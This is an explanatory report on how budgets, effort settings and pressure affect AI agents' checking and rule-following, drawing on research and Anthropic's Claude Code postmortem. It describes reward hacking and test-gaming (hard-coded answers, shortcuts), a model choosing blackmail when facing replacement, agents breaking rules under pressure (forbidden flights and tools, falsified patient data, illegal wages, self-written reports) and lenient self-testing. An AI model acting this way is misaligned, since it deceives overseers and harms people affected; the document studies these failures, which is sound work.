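Context anxiety was also specific to particular models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the company ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the harness it had built for Sonnet 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Opus 4.5 came out about two months after Sonnet 4.5. An operator should therefore test the model it uses, and test again after changing models.

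### What happens inside the model

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) offers a possible explanation for shortcuts under pressure. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and identified a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

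To check that these patterns reflected more than the wording of a text, the researchers changed only a number in some messages. In one, a user reported taking Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. Anthropic stresses that such patterns can influence what the model does, but that this doesn't show the model feels anything.

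The "desperate" pattern is the most relevant to budgets. In one example, it became active deep into a coding session, when Claude noticed how quickly it was using up its tokens. This directly links a shrinking budget to a pattern that can affect behaviour, but it is a single example, and Anthropic doesn't connect it with any skipped check or cheating.

The researchers did connect the "desperate" pattern with cheating in separate coding tasks whose requirements were impossible to meet. In one, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The pattern grew stronger after each failure and spiked when Claude considered cheating. Claude had noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The pattern subsided once the tests passed.

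A pattern that rises before cheating may not cause it, so the researchers also strengthened and weakened the patterns artificially, which is called steering. Claude cheated more often on the impossible tasks when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern and less often when they strengthened the "calm" one.

Steering had similar effects in a test of blackmail. Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out that the executive responsible was having an affair. The "desperate" pattern spiked as Claude reasoned that it had only seven minutes left. An early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across similar scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it.

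These results don't show that an ordinary token budget makes an agent cheat or check less. The coding tasks had no honest solution, whereas an agent with a small budget can usually finish part of the work and say what is missing. Steering sets the strength of the pattern artificially, and a countdown might activate it too weakly to matter. The researchers also measured cheating, which doesn't require an agent to check less; in the addition task, for example, Claude found its shortcut by studying the tests closely.

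The study does give operators a reason not to rely on an agent's tone. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, Claude cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, cheating rose just as much, but Claude's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. An agent that drops a check under pressure might likewise write a calm summary. Pressure may affect more than checks, since *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that came to treat firm rules as negotiable.

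### When a larger budget doesn't help

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that tight budgets are not the main reason for careless work. If they were, larger budgets should make agents more careful. In the study, agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, which mostly checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking, which means satisfying the tests without doing the intended work, as the difference between the two pass rates.

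At each step, an agent revised the program and ran the visible tests, and a search program chose which version to develop further. More steps did not reliably close the gap between the two pass rates, and in several settings the gap grew, especially in the worst cases.

One run on a C compiler shows how a longer search can make the result worse. Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of them and none of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because it compared only visible scores. If the budget had run out before Codex wrote the table, the operator would have received the genuine compiler.

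In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues reprint their team's earlier study of how reward hacking changed as agents took more steps. Agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The agents could measure each piece only in isolation, while the researchers tested whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4 per cent at step 10 to 57.8 per cent at step 100.

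Part of that rise may come from how the researchers counted. They counted code as reward hacking only if its visible speed had improved, and presumably more of the code had improved by step 100. So longer runs produced more misleading successes, but this doesn't necessarily mean that each agent became less honest as it went on.

Deliberate cheating was also rare in *SpecBench* itself. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. That looks more like a lack of thoroughness than cheating, even though the agent had tested its program many times. The agent used its additional steps to rerun tests that couldn't reveal the problem, so a count of its checks would have made it look very thorough.

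The earlier study also tried having the model review its own history for signs of reward hacking. It did this on the graphics code and on ten algorithm problems, with the following rates of reward hacking:

| When the model reviewed its history | Graphics code | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
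| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each improvement gave the best result on the graphics code and the worst on the algorithm problems. It is also hard to see why reviewing 15 per cent of steps would help when reviewing 10 or 20 per cent did not. An operator who pays for more self-review can't count on getting more honest work.

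### More effort and more money

Geng and Liu varied reasoning effort on ten difficult legal tasks, scored against 545 criteria. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did better at high effort than at medium, but its score dropped at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, did better at medium than at low or high, and only the maximum setting beat medium, by a small margin. Higher effort raised the average score, but the gains varied by task. On a few tasks, the score at the highest setting was less than half the score at medium, because the extra reasoning made the agent stick to a wrong approach.

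Ten tasks are too few to establish the best setting for legal work, and some of these reversals could be due to chance. The collapses are harder to dismiss as chance, and they suggest that an agent can think longer without checking more, just as a lawyer can spend another three hours developing an argument without noticing that it relies on the wrong statute.

The agents' records from a much larger test support this. Geng and Liu ran agents on 1,251 legal matters at medium effort. GPT-5.5 took about 29 actions on an average matter, about 27 of them reading or searching. For one memo on European data protection, it went through all 28 documents but did not confirm which decision it was meant to analyse, and it analysed the wrong one.

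Geng and Liu then added required audits of figures, dates, citations and the form of the document, along with written procedures for each task. The share of criteria that GPT-5.5 met rose from 79.8 to 89.9 per cent. The cost per matter appeared to fall from $1.51 to $1.29, although the earlier figure is a less reliable estimate. The agent did much better work without a larger budget, though the written procedures probably account for some of the improvement.

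Spare money didn't prevent shortcuts in *SeVerus* (2026), a test in which agents prove that Rust programs are correct. Each attempt had a budget of $5. An agent running the model Sol mostly used up its budget. Another ran Luna, which cost about one-eighteenth as much per token, and often stopped early for reasons that had no basis in the task. An automatic checker found shortcuts in 13 per cent of Sol's attempts and 24 per cent of Luna's. Most of the shortcuts were supporting claims that the agent had left unproved.

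The agent that was shorter on money therefore took fewer shortcuts. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that a tight budget makes an agent more careful. But an agent may evidently take shortcuts or give up while it can still afford to continue.

The checker mattered more than the spare money. The agents could run it themselves, and when it flagged a shortcut, they usually replaced it with a real proof. Sol eventually solved 67 of its 72 flagged attempts, and Luna solved 101 of its 138. Only three submissions that otherwise passed contained a forbidden shortcut.

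Spending more can improve an agent's work when the money pays for an effective check. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making video games, first as a single agent and then with separate agents for planning, building and testing. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the player. The team of agents produced one that the engineer could play, but cost more than 20 times as much. This is only one comparison, and the planner also made the team's version much more ambitious.

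Even then, the testing agent needed several rounds of adjustment. In early runs it found real problems, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work anyway. It also tended to test superficially and miss unusual cases. A larger budget would have produced more of the same lenient testing.

### Varying only what the agent is told

None of the evidence above isolates the effect of a stated budget on checking. Cognition changed what the model believed, but there are no published counts of the model's checks. The Budget Tracker experiment with search agents combined a countdown with instructions on how to use the remaining budget. Time limits both tell an agent how long it has and stop it when time runs out, and reasoning effort changes how the model works at every step.

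*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these effects more cleanly. During a coding task, one group of agents sees a line with the number of tokens remaining. Another group has the same cap but sees a neutral line about a log entry as a placebo. Without the placebo, any difference between the groups might come from the interruption rather than from seeing the budget. In the main test, an agent attempts each of 136 tasks four times per condition, for 544 runs per condition.

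Further versions vary the wording. One includes an instruction to plan the work and stay within the budget. Another includes a warning that exceeding the budget will end the attempt immediately. Comparing them could show an operator whether the warning makes an agent save tokens for a final test or hand over its work too early.

Success rates alone wouldn't show whether a tight budget made an agent skip useful checks. An agent might stop rerunning tests on unchanged code, also skip a useful final test, and still solve about the same number of tasks. A researcher would have to examine the record of each run and count how often the agent tested its work after the last edit and how often it claimed to have run a test when it hadn't. The total number of checks would be misleading, since an agent that narrows its task has less to check.

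To separate belief from scarcity, an experimenter could also vary the real cap and the stated cap independently. In the worked example, where the task and the check need 75,000 tokens, the four combinations would work like this:

| | Agent told it has 70,000 tokens | Agent told it has 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **It really has 70,000** | It knows that it must leave something out | It may run out during the check |
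| **It really has 200,000** | Any drop in checking comes from what it was told | It has room for everything and knows it |

The bottom row is the important comparison because both groups have enough budget for every check. If the group with the lower stated figure makes fewer checks, the cap itself can't be the cause. Cognition's observation suggests that Sonnet 4.5 would have made fewer checks in that group, and Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that a newer model might not.

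The tasks also have to be hard enough for the budget to matter. In a pilot for *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, agents that received detailed test feedback solved the problem in 26 of 27 runs, mostly with a single call to the model. The researchers switched to sparser feedback because an agent that succeeds on its first call rarely has to choose between working and checking. They had also planned to run the main test with a frontier model on problems from full code repositories, but they had no budget for it.

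## A faster default in Claude Code and what it cost

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to make the agent faster, then raised it again after users complained that the agent's work had got worse. This is the best-documented case of users reporting worse work after a company sped up a deployed agent, but it wasn't a controlled experiment.

### Three changes to save time and tokens

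When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's 23 April postmortem, explains that the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Long thinking also used up subscribers' allowances faster. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks".

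Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and told users in an in-product dialog. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", so the company was openly trading some thoroughness for speed.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first added a startup notice and an effort selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

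According to the postmortem, that resolved the issue, but the changelog shows that the 7 April release restored high effort only for business plans and for customers who paid by usage or used Claude Code through a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans waited until 22 April, according to Anthropic's release note for that day. A Max subscriber who never changed the setting therefore spent seven weeks on medium effort.

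The second change was meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so the reasons for each edit are available on later turns. After a session has been idle for an hour, Anthropic's servers no longer store the conversation and have to process all of it again. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to remove the older reasoning once at that point, leaving less to process. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

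In the online shop example, an agent with this bug could still see that it had edited the refund code, but not why. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The change that caused the bug was meant to save tokens, but it used more of them because it stopped Anthropic's servers from reusing stored text. The company believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

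The third change came on 16 April, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. But when Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed lines from its instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

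### Fewer files read before each edit

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of session logs. LeadDev attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD. It is also on the GitHub account of Ben Vanik, whose own sessions it appears to cover. Claude wrote it from the logs of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, which contained 234,760 tool calls. Most of the work was difficult systems programming, such as graphics drivers, and agents often ran for more than half an hour without help.

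Its main measure is reads per edit, the number of times the agent reads a file for each edit it makes. This fell from 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. Some of the resulting damage was easy to see, such as new code inserted between a function and the comment that described it.

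Reading a file before changing it is preparation, so a fall in reads per edit is a loss of thoroughness in Hollnagel's sense. Reads per edit doesn't directly measure checking, and the analysis doesn't count how often the agent ran tests. But Hallie says effort controls both how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, so verification may well have fallen too.

The ratio can also fall for harmless reasons. An agent writing new code has less to read than one repairing old code, and an agent that makes a change in five small edits has a lower ratio than one that makes it in a single edit.

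The analysis also tried to measure thinking, which was harder because Claude Code began hiding it from users on 5 March and hid all of it from 12 March. The logs still contained a code, called a signature, for each block of thinking. In 7,146 blocks with visible thinking, signature length correlated closely with thinking length (a correlation of 0.971), so the analysis used it to estimate the length of hidden blocks. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. The median was about 600 after Claude Code had hidden all thinking.

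Some of the other figures are much weaker. Vanik wrote a script that stopped the agent from finishing when it used phrases such as "good stopping point" or blamed a fault on earlier code. The analysis reports that the script was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the script may not have existed before then. The listed categories also add up to 149, not 173.

The analysis also claims that the agent made 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, partly because poor work needed so much correction. But it lists 5,608 user prompts and only 1,498 requests for February. Since a prompt normally leads to at least one request, the February records must be incomplete.

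### Anthropic's two replies

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied to the analysis on 6 April. He said that hiding the thinking changed only what users saw, not how much the model thought. It saved time because Anthropic no longer had to summarize the thinking for display.

The analysis gives the hiding of Claude Code's thinking as the likely cause of the decline, but its own estimates support Cherny. The median thinking block was about as long after the thinking was hidden as it had been just before.

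Cherny pointed to two other changes. With the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, Anthropic had turned on adaptive thinking by default, which lets the model decide how long to think at each turn. The second change was the move to medium effort, which he dated to 3 March and defended as a good balance for most users. He said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers, and the company made high effort their default the next day.

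Later, a user who was still getting poor results sent records of five conversations. Cherny read them and found that effort had been high on every request, so the medium default wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off as a temporary workaround.

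Five conversations from one dissatisfied user can't show how often this happened, but the finding means that an operator who pays for high effort may still get turns with no thinking. The workaround had mixed results. One user said it made a huge difference, while the user who had sent the records soon reported more bad answers. The workaround is also no longer available on newer models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always uses adaptive thinking and rejects requests that set a fixed thinking budget.

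### How much the default explains

The weekly figures show how badly the dates fit a simple story in which Anthropic lowered the effort and the agent stopped reading.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | What changed that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | The logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
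| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default; Claude Code starts hiding thinking |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Claude Code hides all thinking |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The bug that discards reasoning appears |
| 30 March | 1.6 | The logs end on 1 April |

More than half of the fall in reads per edit came before the default changed on 4 March. The average was about 3.0 in the last two weeks of February and about 2.0 in the three full weeks after the change. Medium effort could therefore account for a drop of about a third, but not for the whole fall from 6.6. Estimates of thinking length suggest it played an even smaller role, since they had already fallen by two-thirds by late February and changed little afterwards.

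The other two changes in the postmortem explain even less, because the bug appeared after the period the 2.0 figure covers and the 25-word limit came two weeks after the logs ended.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but so do other explanations. Because Opus 4.6 launched in February, the early sessions may have run on an older model that behaved differently. The early figures also come from far fewer edits. The percentages imply about 1,200 up to 12 February and about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March.

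Vanik's workload also grew, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February to five to ten or more across ten projects by early March. About a quarter of the requests in March came from subagents. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users suspected another cause was Claude Code handing tasks to subagents that ran on Haiku, a cheaper model. The postmortem doesn't address this possibility.

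Many users believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and quietly rationing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. Vanik's logs offer little support for rationing. After 8 March, the median thinking block was shorter in the evening and at night than during US West Coast working hours. The analysis attributes low values at 5 pm and 7 pm to heavy load, but those hours were selected after the data had been examined.

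Other measurements are inconclusive. Nolan cites the head of a security company, who said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan doesn't explain how the team measured it. He also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of tasks, compared with 51 and 50 per cent for two older Claude models. Those differences are too small to suggest a sharp decline.

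Anthropic compared the two effort levels before it changed the default, but its postmortem doesn't include the scores. The main evidence against medium effort is therefore Anthropic's admission that it was "the wrong tradeoff". That admission carries some weight because the company had both the test results and the complaints, and had defended the setting only weeks earlier.

### What the tests missed

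Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made the model less capable, but the company underestimated how much this would matter to users. One likely reason is that a result for "the majority of tasks" is weak evidence about the hardest ones, where skipping a file does the most harm. Another is that evaluations usually score the finished work. An agent that edits a file without reading it often gets the edit right and then scores as well as one that read the file first. Its score drops only when the shortcut fails, as it eventually did for the saw operator.

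The bug got past even more checks, including human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments inside the company helped hide it. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later reran its review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

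Users noticed the decline before it showed up in evaluations, but Anthropic had trouble telling their early reports from ordinary complaints. The three changes affected different groups at different times, so together they looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic now promises to run broader evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

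### When users leave the default alone

Most users kept medium effort even after Anthropic had shown them how to change it. Some may have preferred quicker answers, for example when adjusting a simple web page. Others may never have connected the poorer work with the setting. One user who replied to Cherny hadn't known about the change until the quality of the work "nosedived", and lost about a day fixing it. Since both groups keep the default, the number of people who keep it is poor evidence that it is a good default.

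Because of the reversal, people who had been happy with medium now wait longer and use more of their allowance unless they lower the setting themselves.

Defaults have continued to change with each model. Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026) lists high as the default effort level for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Developers who call the models directly and have never set an effort level will move from high to medium, with no error message, when they switch from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. This doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, because Anthropic says Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. The company advises operators to set the level explicitly and repeat their tests when they change models.

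## Judging whether pressure leads agents to break rules

An agent that skips a test hasn't necessarily broken a rule. In the online shop example, the operator asked for a fix to the discount and said nothing about testing, so an agent that handed over its work after one test would have been careless but not disobedient. If the operator had told it to run all the tests before every hand-over, stopping after one would have broken a rule. *HINTBench* (2026), which classifies mistakes that agents make when nobody is attacking them, makes a similar distinction. It counts skipping a necessary check or confirmation as a breach of procedure if the user had authorised the action and the agent was able to carry it out.

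An agent can also break a rule without skipping any work. In a case from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), an agent repaired every component, ran all the checks, and then replaced the passing reports with ones it had written itself. Its reports were truthful, but the rules required reports generated by the checks.

An operator can estimate the cost of skipping a check and may decide that the saving is worth the risk. For some rules, that trade-off isn't acceptable. Few operators would want an agent to copy customers' card details into a test file, however many tokens it saved. If pressure makes agents break rules as well as skip checks, a tight budget could do more harm than the earlier calculations suggest.

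### A deadline and a ban on flights

The most direct study of this question is Jiang and Tang's *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, from March 2026. It describes three sources of pressure. Resources can run short, as when a step limit leaves too little room for the required checks. The environment can obstruct the agent, as when tools keep failing. And people can stress a task's urgency, plead, or point out a forbidden shortcut.

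Jiang and Tang adapted 1,000 tasks in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and medicine so that the user's goal conflicted with a rule. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 am without air travel. It searched the trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. When the user had stressed the urgency, the agent reasoned that the strict policy led to failure and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the user had not stressed it, the agent explained that no permitted route was available and refused.

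The main measure is the share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step, averaged over the run.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure, with pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | – |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure, but GPT-4o broke more than a quarter of the rules even under low pressure. Not every breach was dangerous. For example, one rule in the travel tasks is not to visit the same restaurant twice.

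Asking the agent to criticise its own plan before acting didn't help. GPT-4o's score still fell from 0.709 to 0.529, and its reasoning contained slightly more arguments for ignoring the rules. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions didn't help GPT-4o either, but it raised Qwen3-32B's score under high pressure from 0.328 to 0.409.

Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning speeds up the decline because capable models are good at justifying violations. A judge model did find far more such justifications from GPT-4o than from Qwen3-8B, but the scores support the claim less. GPT-4o lost 23 per cent of its low-pressure score and Qwen3-8B lost 24 per cent, so the stronger model fell further in absolute terms mainly because it started higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 32 per cent, which fits the claim better.

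The success rates are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's rose from 60.9 to 69.0 per cent under pressure, which Jiang and Tang take as a sign that it traded rules for results. However, they counted a task as a success if the agent reached the goal, even if it broke a rule, or if it gave a reasoned refusal when no permitted solution existed. An agent that booked the forbidden flight and one that properly refused could therefore both succeed. The success rates of Gemini and both Qwen models fell under pressure, so breaking more rules didn't reliably raise the success rate.

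### Keeping pressure away from the planner

Jiang and Tang's remedy, pressure isolation, splits the agent's work between two calls to a model. The first reduces the user's messages and the raw error logs to a summary of the goal and the current state of the task. The second plans the next step from that summary alone. In the Tokyo case, the summary would include the deadline, the ban on flights and the train times, but not the user's pleading or a long series of failed searches.

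The benefit was large only for Gemini, whose score under high pressure rose by 0.090, compared with 0.016 for GPT-4o and 0.026 for Qwen3-32B. Jiang and Tang emphasise the gap between scores under low and high pressure, which makes the remedy look better for Qwen3-32B than it was. Its gap shrank from 0.130 to 0.047, but about two-thirds of that reduction came from a lower score under low pressure. Repeating the rules had helped Qwen3-32B more.

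Even with isolation, more than half of Gemini's original drop and nearly nine-tenths of GPT-4o's remained. The summaries may still have conveyed some of the pressure. Much of the drop may also have come from the conflict between the goal and the rule, which no summary can remove.

If this idea is applied to a token budget, the planner can't see the budget and so can't reserve tokens for a final check. An operator could instead tell the planner how many tokens are left and filter out any warnings about the consequences of running out, but Jiang and Tang didn't test this.

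### A theory about budgets without a budget experiment

These results are weak evidence about tight budgets in particular. The models are old, and the main experiments used urgent requests and blocked routes rather than different token budgets. In a preliminary test, agents followed fewer rules when given more than 50 steps instead of the usual 10 to 20, but this lengthened the job without tightening the budget.

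Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, put limited resources at the centre of a theory. In simplified form, they describe pressure as

(work still required ÷ resources left) × urgency

When this exceeds the weight the agent gives to its rules, breaking a rule becomes the better option. Jiang and colleagues stress that the expression is conceptual and not meant for calculating actual values. They also say pressure must grow without limit as the budget nears zero, even if everything goes smoothly.

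The ratio of remaining work to remaining budget doesn't necessarily rise as an agent uses tokens, because the remaining work shrinks too. In the worked example, the task and the check together need 75,000 tokens. With a budget of 80,000, the ratio starts at 0.94 and falls to 0.75 once the agent has used 60,000. With a budget of 70,000, it rises from 1.07 to 1.5 over the same 60,000 tokens. On this reading, a budget creates growing pressure only if it is too small for the job. The follow-up reports the same experimental results as the original study, so it can't settle the matter.

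### When the permitted tool never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) varied the pressure more systematically. It gave agents 979 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an agent copying itself or acquiring resources. Each task offered a safe tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The tools were simulated, so they could do no real harm.

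The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that it hadn't caused the error. The agent had up to 12 turns to respond before any pressure began. It then received up to 12 increasingly severe messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. The senders ranged from automated systems to senior executives. A run ended as soon as the agent used the forbidden tool.

Sehwag and colleagues repeated each task with six kinds of pressure, three of them related to budgets. They shortened the deadline from more than six months to less than an hour. They warned the agent of financial losses to the organisation. They also told it that processing power was dwindling and tool calls were getting more expensive, until it supposedly had one call left. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent used the forbidden tool.

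| Model | No pressure | Deadlines | Money | Computing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 44.4 | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 48.2 |

Rule-breaking depended far more on the model than on the kind of pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3 looked almost equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool about seven times as often. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, more than 99 per cent of their answers were "no".

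The figures probably overstate the effect of pressure itself. An agent had 12 turns before the pressure began and up to 144 afterwards, while the safe tool kept failing. Some agents might eventually have tried the forbidden tool even if the messages had only asked them to continue. The other three kinds of pressure (threats to the agent's survival, offers of power and hints that nobody was watching) produced similar averages of 43 to 48 per cent. If such different messages have much the same effect, their content may matter less than the repeated failures and prompting.

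The timing of the violations supports the same conclusion. On average, models made 23 per cent of their forbidden choices after the first and mildest message, more than after any later one. Sehwag and colleagues see this as evidence that models quickly stop behaving safely under pressure. It could also mean that another request to finish the task was enough to prompt the violations, even without pressure.

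The forbidden tool's name had a clearer effect. One name changed from referring to forced privilege escalation to referring to enabling direct log access, while the tool and the warnings stayed the same. With such harmless-sounding names, the share of tasks in which o4-mini used the forbidden tool rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. This matters for checks because forbidden shortcuts in ordinary work tend to have harmless-sounding names too, such as a "quick mode" that skips the tests but seems like a sensible way to save tokens.

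### Targets that can't be met within the rules

In both studies, people were often pressing the agent to finish. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) also tested agents that had only a target to meet. It compared them with agents whose user asked them to break a rule, and with agents pressed to break one by someone else, such as a manager. The agents worked in simulated economies, where they managed investments, quoted prices, advised clients, set wages or ran a delivery platform.

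When given only an objective, the eight models broke rules in between 10.1 per cent (GLM-5) and 29.5 per cent (the small model Qwen2.5-7B) of the actions they took. These rates cover many objectives, such as cutting wage costs or raising sales, and many kinds of violation, including hidden fees and misuse of private data. They exclude cases where the agent took no action.

The clearest example involves a limit on how much of a fund an agent may put into one risky asset. When given a return target but not asked to exceed the limit, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded it 92 per cent of the time, o3-mini 55 per cent and GPT-5.4 just 2 per cent. None of the eight models exceeded it when the user explicitly asked them to, perhaps because the request made the rule easier to recognise.

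Across all the cases, however, explicit requests led to more violations than objectives alone in six of the eight models. In the minimum wage case, for example, GPT-5.4 never broke the rule when given only an objective, but broke it 44 per cent of the time when the user asked it to.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with memory of earlier decisions. The target became harder every ten periods for one group and stayed the same for a matched group. In the investment task, every agent followed the position limit for the first ten periods. When the target then became impossible to reach with permitted trades, the average violation rate rose to 87.5 per cent, and it was still 84.0 per cent in the last ten periods. Agents whose target stayed the same never broke the limit.

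This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a demand can cause violations, because the groups differed only in the target. It also shows that a good record on single decisions may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves under pressure. GPT-5.4 exceeded the position limit in 2 per cent of single cases but did so every time once the target was out of reach, so a manager watching for a gradual rise in violations would have had no warning.

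In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 obeyed the legal minimum and missed the target, so a target that can't be met legally doesn't always lead to a violation.

Stronger pressure may cause few additional violations if agents already break a rule under mild pressure. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of agents handled customer complaints with a $40 quarterly cap on compensation. Payments that were individually permitted added up to more than the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overspending brought no measurable benefit, as the teams met their service targets equally rarely in both conditions.

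### Newer models

Newer models don't reliably follow rules better under pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) used 40 scenarios in which an agent could meet a performance target by breaking a rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. Minimax-M2.7 called the test results of 25 ineligible patients "data entry errors" and overwrote them.

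The researchers ran each scenario twice, once with an explicit demand for the result and once with only an incentive to achieve it. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2 per cent of its runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8 per cent. Li and colleagues compared current models with their predecessors and found that the rate had fallen in five product families and risen in four.

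Opus 4.7 broke no rules in the 40 scenarios, but with so few, its true failure rate could still be almost 9 per cent. GPT-5.5 broke rules slightly more often when given only an incentive (25.0 per cent) than when given an explicit demand (17.5 per cent), so an operator can't prevent violations just by avoiding forceful wording.

The four main studies tested older models, which limits how well their results apply to current agents. None tested a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model, so their percentages are not estimates of how often those models break rules.

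### From deadlines and money to tokens

These findings may apply to token limits because an agent can infer from either a one-hour deadline or a 5,000-token budget that it may not finish. In PropensityBench, messages about scarce computing resources had about the same effect as messages about deadlines and money. Cognition's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a model's belief about how much space it has left can also change how it works, even when no one pleads with it or threatens it. An agent with a token limit is especially likely to skip a required check, because doing so directly saves tokens.

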